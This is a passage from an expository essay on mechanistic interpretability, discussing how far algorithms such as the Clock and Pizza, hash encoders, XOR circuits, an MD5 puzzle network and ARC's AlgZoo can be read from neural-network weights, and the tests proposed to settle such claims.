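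But the measurements by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also show a remaining difference between networks with fixed and ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues had calculated gradient symmetricity on a sample of 100 combinations of two inputs and an output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated it over all 205,379, then compared the two kinds of network using a statistical distance that is 0 for identical distributions. The distance was 0.78 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance. They conclude that the two kinds of network are very close under all metrics, which is hard to reconcile with the distance of 0.78. They are right that neither measure classifies every network correctly.

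A more basic problem with the two measures is that they can show that a network differs from the Pizza, but not that it has learned the Clock. The side-by-side networks had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, which should indicate a Clock, yet they lack the attention that a Clock uses to multiply. Zhong and colleagues had already noticed very high distance irrelevance in such networks.

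Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different stages of the network. Zhong and colleagues looked at logits and gradients, which reflect the whole network, while Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues looked mainly at what enters the neurons. Two networks could have nearly the same neuron inputs and still differ in their output. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that, with ordinary attention, a few first-layer neurons respond to a wave in the sum a + b as well as to separate waves in a and b. They interpret this as attention acting as a weak non-linear layer, but it could also be a small amount of the multiplication that the Clock requires. Removing only the a + b component from these neurons would help to decide between these readings. If accuracy stayed the same and the gradients became symmetric, the network would be a Pizza with a minor extra component. If accuracy fell sharply, the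 multiplication would be essential.

### Ordinary addition in language models

Language models also learn ordinary addition, where sums don't wrap around. Researchers disagree about how they do this too. Some find trigonometric representations of numbers, while others find a collection of heuristics that each help with certain sums.

One model could use both circles and rough rules. The last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, which a circle with ten positions handles well. For 27 + 48, the digits 7 and 8 are at 0.7 and 0.8 of a turn, which add up to 1.5 turns, the position of 5. This circle can't distinguish 75 from 65 or 85. A circle with a hundred positions can, but it places 75 and 76 only 3.6 degrees apart. A rough rule that puts the answer between 70 and 79 would be enough to supply the tens digit, even if it worked only for inputs of about that size.

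Rotating the ten-position circle for one of the inputs by a tenth of a turn could separate the two contributions. The last digit of the answer should change by 1, and the tens digit should usually stay the same if it comes from separate heuristics.

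## How far an algorithm can be read from trained weights

Researchers have studied modular addition for years in small networks with exact mathematics, and they still disagree about which algorithm these networks learn. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as implementing an algorithm. Almost every network, including untrained ones, meets a loose enough standard.

### When every network is a hash encoder

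He, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, applied a very loose standard. For each input, they recorded each of a network's ReLU neurons as 1 if it was active and 0 if it was inactive. They treated this list as the input's hash code and concluded that ordinary trained classifiers are hash encoders.

They support this with two measures. The redundancy ratio is (n − m)/n, where n inputs produce m different codes, so it is 0 when every input has its own code. Categorisation accuracy measures how well a simple method recovers the inputs' classes from the codes alone. For five image classifiers trained on the MNIST digits, the redundancy ratio was almost zero, and a nearest-neighbour search on the codes classified 98.6 to 99.5 percent of the digits correctly. K-means, which groups the codes without using labels, had an accuracy of 69.9 to 99.95 percent.

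A low redundancy ratio is easy to achieve because forty neurons allow about 1.1 trillion codes. If each neuron were an independent coin toss, the chance that at least two of MNIST's 60,000 training images shared a code would be about 0.16 percent. Real neurons are correlated, but He and colleagues found that even an untrained network had a redundancy ratio of almost 0 on MNIST.

Categorisation accuracy did rise with training, but this would happen however the network worked, because a classifier has to make images of the same class easier to group. High categorisation accuracy and low redundancy can also conflict. In networks with five hidden layers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the codes from later layers allowed better categorisation but were more redundant. A layer that gave every image in a class the same code would categorise perfectly and have a redundancy ratio near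 1.

The untrained network is closer than the trained one to a textbook hash. If its biases are zero, the pattern of active neurons in its first layer consists of the signs of a random projection, which is the standard form of locality-sensitive hashing. To show that training produces a hash, one would have to find a hash-like property that the network has only after training.

It would also be necessary to show that later layers use the code. He and colleagues trained separate classifiers on the codes, which shows only that the codes contain the information needed for classification. A more direct test would set every active neuron to its average active value, leaving only the on-off pattern, and check whether the network still gave the same answers.

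The codes also failed to separate random inputs, with a redundancy ratio above 0.8. This counts against calling them hash codes, since an ordinary hash function scatters any inputs. The scale of the inputs may explain part of the result. He and colleagues drew the random inputs from a ball of radius 1, while a typical MNIST image is a vector of length about 9, so the neurons' biases may have outweighed the differences between such short vectors.

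### Several explanations for one network

A stricter standard requires each step of the algorithm to correspond to something inside the network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation can meet this standard. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its possible circuits, meaning parts of the network that connect inputs to outputs.

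A smaller example shows how two explanations can compete. Suppose neuron 1 computes h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), neuron 2 computes h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1), and the network answers 1 if 3h₁ − 2h₂ is above 1/2.

| Inputs that are on | h₁ | h₂ | 3h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

XOR is true when OR is true and AND is false. Neuron 1 could represent OR, with any value above 0 counting as true, and neuron 2 could represent AND, with only the value 3 counting as true. But the roles could also be reversed, so that OR is true when neuron 2 is above 0 and AND is true when neuron 1 is 2. Both explanations fit all four inputs.

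An interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one run into another, can distinguish the two explanations. Suppose both inputs are off, but neuron 2 is given the value 1, which it has when one input is on. Under the second explanation, OR is true and AND is false, so the answer should be 1. The network calculates −2 and answers 0, as the first explanation predicts. The first explanation matches the network's answer for all nine combinations of the neurons' values.

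Searching without such interventions, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the steps, requiring every interchange intervention to have the predicted effect. They still found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

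When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search without interventions and from 8 to 3,700 in the search with them. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease levelled off after four gates.

These counts exaggerate the problem for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they contain the same algorithm and differ only in which neurons carry it out. This difference may not matter to someone asking whether a network contains a Bloom filter. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. By comparison, a network that adds modulo 113 has 12,769 input pairs.

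The problem also occurs in a larger network. Méloux and colleagues trained one with two layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The small final part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these also works with the rest of the network left intact, so the whole network has at least that many.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can help predict or control a network without being the only one. They cite an earlier dispute in which critics warned that interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how a network works. Defenders of the method replied that its explanations still allowed prediction and control. That reply is reasonable if control is the goal, but anyone who claims that a network uses one algorithm and not another has to rule out the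 other. In these experiments, preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one.

### When the map does the work

In the XOR example, each step of the algorithm had its own neuron. In larger networks, a step may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore transform the activations with an adjustable map, swap some of the transformed numbers between two runs, and reverse the transformation. They train the map so that the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. If an algorithm passes this test, it is a causal abstraction of the network. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output.

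The map is usually a linear one, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit the test excludes almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
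- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Since different inputs have different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from them and compute every variable in the algorithm. After a swap, it can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct. This is close to what the redundancy ratio measures. Sutter and colleagues prove that untrained transformers almost always keep their inputs distinct, if their numbers have unlimited precision. It is less certain that the network can produce every output the algorithm requires, because the softmax bottleneck could prevent it.

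They tested the argument on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, using the indirect object identification task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible eight-layer map, swaps were nearly perfectly accurate throughout the largest model's training, even before the first step, although the model only began to master the task at about step 3,000.

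Linear maps gave more sensible results. Their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues see this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, but they can't justify the preference formally. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Testing the map on new inputs is a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. An untrained control and a test on new inputs would therefore catch many spurious matches.

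The theorem is a weaker objection to claims that don't use a trained map. Gibson identified his Bloom filter from individual neurons and the network's own weights, and Stander and colleagues tested their cosets on individual neurons. A flexible map can't have created those explanations, though they may be incomplete.

### The program behind the labels

In February 2023 Stephen Casper set two challenges that tested whether the ambiguity disappears when a known program produced the training labels. In each, participants received a trained network and had to work out how it functioned and recover the hidden program that had labelled its training data.

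The second network was a transformer that assigned one of two labels to a pair of whole numbers between 0 and 112. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) report working out how the network labels points, but not finding the program that generated the labels. They argue that recovering this program would be intractable because the network never learned it. The transformer seemed to label new points by interpolating from nearby training examples. Casper accepted this as a solution, with the caveat that it contained no pseudocode.

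Many programs agree on a limited set of examples, and a network can fit the examples without learning any of those programs. Even someone who has the original program still has to find out what the network does. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn recovered the labelling function in the first challenge, which used an image classifier. Casper confirmed their answer, and Heimersheim later added intervention tests. So researchers can sometimes recover the program from a network, but only if the network has learned something close to it.

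Another reader later argued that the transformer does have a coherent algorithm. If the pairs are arranged in a grid, each row has a simple pattern, such as one label on the left and the other on the right. In this account, the neurons learn rules for labelling parts of a row. Four of the 1,024 neurons reproduced 98.7 percent of the network's answers with the rest of the MLP and the residual stream set to zero. This doesn't necessarily contradict the interpolation account, since a network could learn the patterns and still interpolate to estimate where the label changes in each row.

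The same reader wrote down transformer weights that reproduced the original program perfectly, which shows that a transformer can carry out the proposed method. But the trained network makes mistakes, mainly near the curved boundaries between the two labels. Neither account explains why the mistakes occur there, so the perfect version leaves out some of the best evidence about what the trained network is doing.

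### A network built to compute a hash

Interpreting a network can be hard even when it implements a textbook algorithm exactly. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle network with all its weights. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost every input. Its designers set the weights by hand, as whole numbers, in about 2,500 linear layers.

A university student called Alex began with the last two layers, which compare 16 numbers with 16 stored ones. For each pair v and x, they calculate

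ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v = x and 0 otherwise. For example, if v is 3 more than x, it gives 2 − 6 + 4 = 0. With a bias of −15, the network then outputs 1 only if all 16 numbers match. The neuron that checks whether all of a Bloom filter's bits are on works the same way.

The remaining layers were much harder to interpret. Alex tried to find the right input by treating the network as a system of equations. He simplified it from about two million nodes to 75,000, but the solver never finished. He then limited the values each node could take and used a solver for logical formulas. This reduced the problem to 20,000 variables but still did not find the input.

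He made progress by guessing what the designers had wanted. A solvable puzzle that resists this kind of search might contain a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash. The pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, which also suggested a hash. He ran texts through the network and calculated several common hashes of the same texts. The numbers entering the final comparison matched MD5, a hash that turns a text of any length into 16 bytes.

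However, the network doesn't compute MD5 correctly for every input. Alex found that its results were wrong for texts longer than 32 characters because the first seven layers stored the text's length incorrectly. He traced the error, which Jane Street hadn't known about, by matching the variables in an ordinary MD5 program to neurons throughout the network. Claims about trained networks carry the same risk, since a proposed algorithm can match the network on every tested input and still be wrong outside the tested range.

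Even a correct explanation didn't solve the puzzle, because MD5 is designed to be hard to reverse. Alex eventually found the right text by trying pairs of English words, a format Jane Street had hinted at in the puzzle. His first attempt failed because his list of 10,000 words was too short.

### Trained networks with a few hundred parameters

The puzzle network had features that trained networks usually lack, including whole-number weights and repeated blocks. *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains trained networks that are far smaller, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, but still hard to explain. The ones ARC has studied most receive a list of numbers and have to give the position of the second largest.

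These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of activations h. After reading the number x_t, the network calculates

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W h_t + u x_t)

where W is a matrix of weights and u is a list of weights. After the last number, another matrix converts h into one logit for each position.

For lists of two numbers, the network with two neurons has ten parameters. ARC shows that a hand-coded version can solve the task perfectly. After it reads both numbers, its neurons hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), so only the neuron for the correct answer is active. For the list 3, 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, and the network outputs the first position because 3 is the second largest number.

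The trained version is slightly less accurate. The difference between its two logits has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that change between six regions of the plane. In four regions, unequal coefficients cause no errors. In the other two, the coefficients must be almost equal, and they differ by only about one part in 2,048. The network is therefore wrong only when the two numbers are extremely close. This gives a predicted error rate of 1/(2π × 2,048), or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate.

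ARC defines an explanation as an estimate like this one, made by reasoning from the weights instead of running the network on examples. It judges explanations by two standards.

The first criterion is whether the estimate is at least as accurate as random testing with the same amount of computation. For a network that is 95.3 percent accurate, testing 10,000 random lists typically gives an estimate that is off by about 0.2 percentage points. The ten-parameter explanation easily passes, because a handful of calculations gives an estimate as precise as one from tens of thousands of tests.

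The second standard, surprise accounting, is stricter. It counts the bits of unexplained coincidence that remain. For the ten-parameter network, ARC had to check 14 yes-or-no facts about the signs and sizes of the weights and four about which coefficients were larger, which add one bit each. It also had to check two near-equalities, which add 11 bits each because each would occur by chance about once in 2,048 times. The total is 40 bits. ARC considers an explanation complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network, and thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this condition.

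Checking each region separately doesn't work for larger networks, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For a network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work, and believes it more or less understands the result. The next network it studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, and takes ten numbers as input. ARC has only partly explained it.

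Several of the neurons hold approximately the largest number so far, or the largest when one of the recent numbers is left out. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second largest. ARC used this idea to hand-code a network that is 99 percent accurate, compared with 95.3 percent for the trained one. But the hand-coded network has 22 neurons instead of 16, and ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to it. Most of the 11 neurons that the partial explanation doesn't cover have dense connections.

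One reader has since approximated the activations of four neurons from the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with an R² of 0.992. Another found that the hidden state follows a spiral whose angle encodes the position. ARC's challenge is to turn such observations into an accuracy estimate as good as one from random testing. Deducing the patterns from the weights is harder than observing them in the activations, and no one seems to have published a solution yet.

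### Stronger tests

One response is to define more precisely what counts as an explanation. *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) gives a set of axioms that an explanation should satisfy, inspired by a computer science technique for approximating what a program does. Axioms make a claim easier to check, although several explanations could still satisfy them.

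Another test of an explanation is whether it predicts individual errors. A curve of error rates can mislead, as it did with an attention head in GPT-2 that Balogh first counted as a Bloom filter but later withdrew from the count. Predicting which inputs will fail is harder than matching such a curve. In Gibson's network, the tokens' codes should determine exactly which tokens outside each set the network will wrongly accept. If only one input token supplies a position needed for a false positive, blocking that token should remove the false positive. If both predictions held, that would be strong evidence that the network uses the codes as a Bloom filter does. That evidence still wouldn't explain the parts of the network that have little effect on these errors, such as the small weights that Gibson couldn't account for.

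If a hand-coded replacement performs worse than the trained network, as happened with the fact-storing networks, the proposed algorithm can't explain the trained network's performance. Equal accuracy is only weak evidence that two networks work alike, because two networks that are each right 95 percent of the time can disagree on 10 percent of inputs. A better comparison would check whether they make the same mistakes and respond the same way to the same intervention. These checks are necessary because different methods can solve the same task, as the Clock and the Pizza both do for modular addition.

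A third approach derives a guaranteed minimum accuracy from the explanation, as Wu and colleagues did for permutation networks. Gross and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, on one-layer transformers that find the largest of several numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 can form about 16.8 million lists. If an explanation shows, for instance, that one part of the network always gives larger numbers more weight, the proof can treat many of these lists together.

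Gross and colleagues found that more detailed understanding led to more efficient proofs. They also used the proved minimum accuracy to judge explanations, since a minimum close to the real accuracy suggests that the explanation describes the network well. A mistaken explanation can weaken the guarantee or lengthen the proof, but it can't make the guarantee false, because the proof checks everything it relies on against the weights.

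But a correct explanation can also give a weak guarantee if it leaves many small errors, because the proof has to assume the worst case for them. Suppose an explanation accounts for a logit except for 100 errors, each equal to +0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1 in either direction. A proof that doesn't establish the signs has to allow for a total of 10, which could easily exceed the correct answer's lead. Gross and colleagues call these structureless errors and identify their accumulation as a key obstacle.

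Even a short proof with a strong guarantee doesn't single out one explanation, because two different explanations could lead to equally good proofs. The proofs by Gross and colleagues produced no qualitatively new insights into their networks, which had attention layers but no MLPs.

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens, which is also ARC's approach. To make such an estimate, one can assume that the 100 leftovers mostly cancel. The estimate would be wrong if training had aligned the leftovers so that they add up, and unlike a proof, it provides no guarantee against that error.
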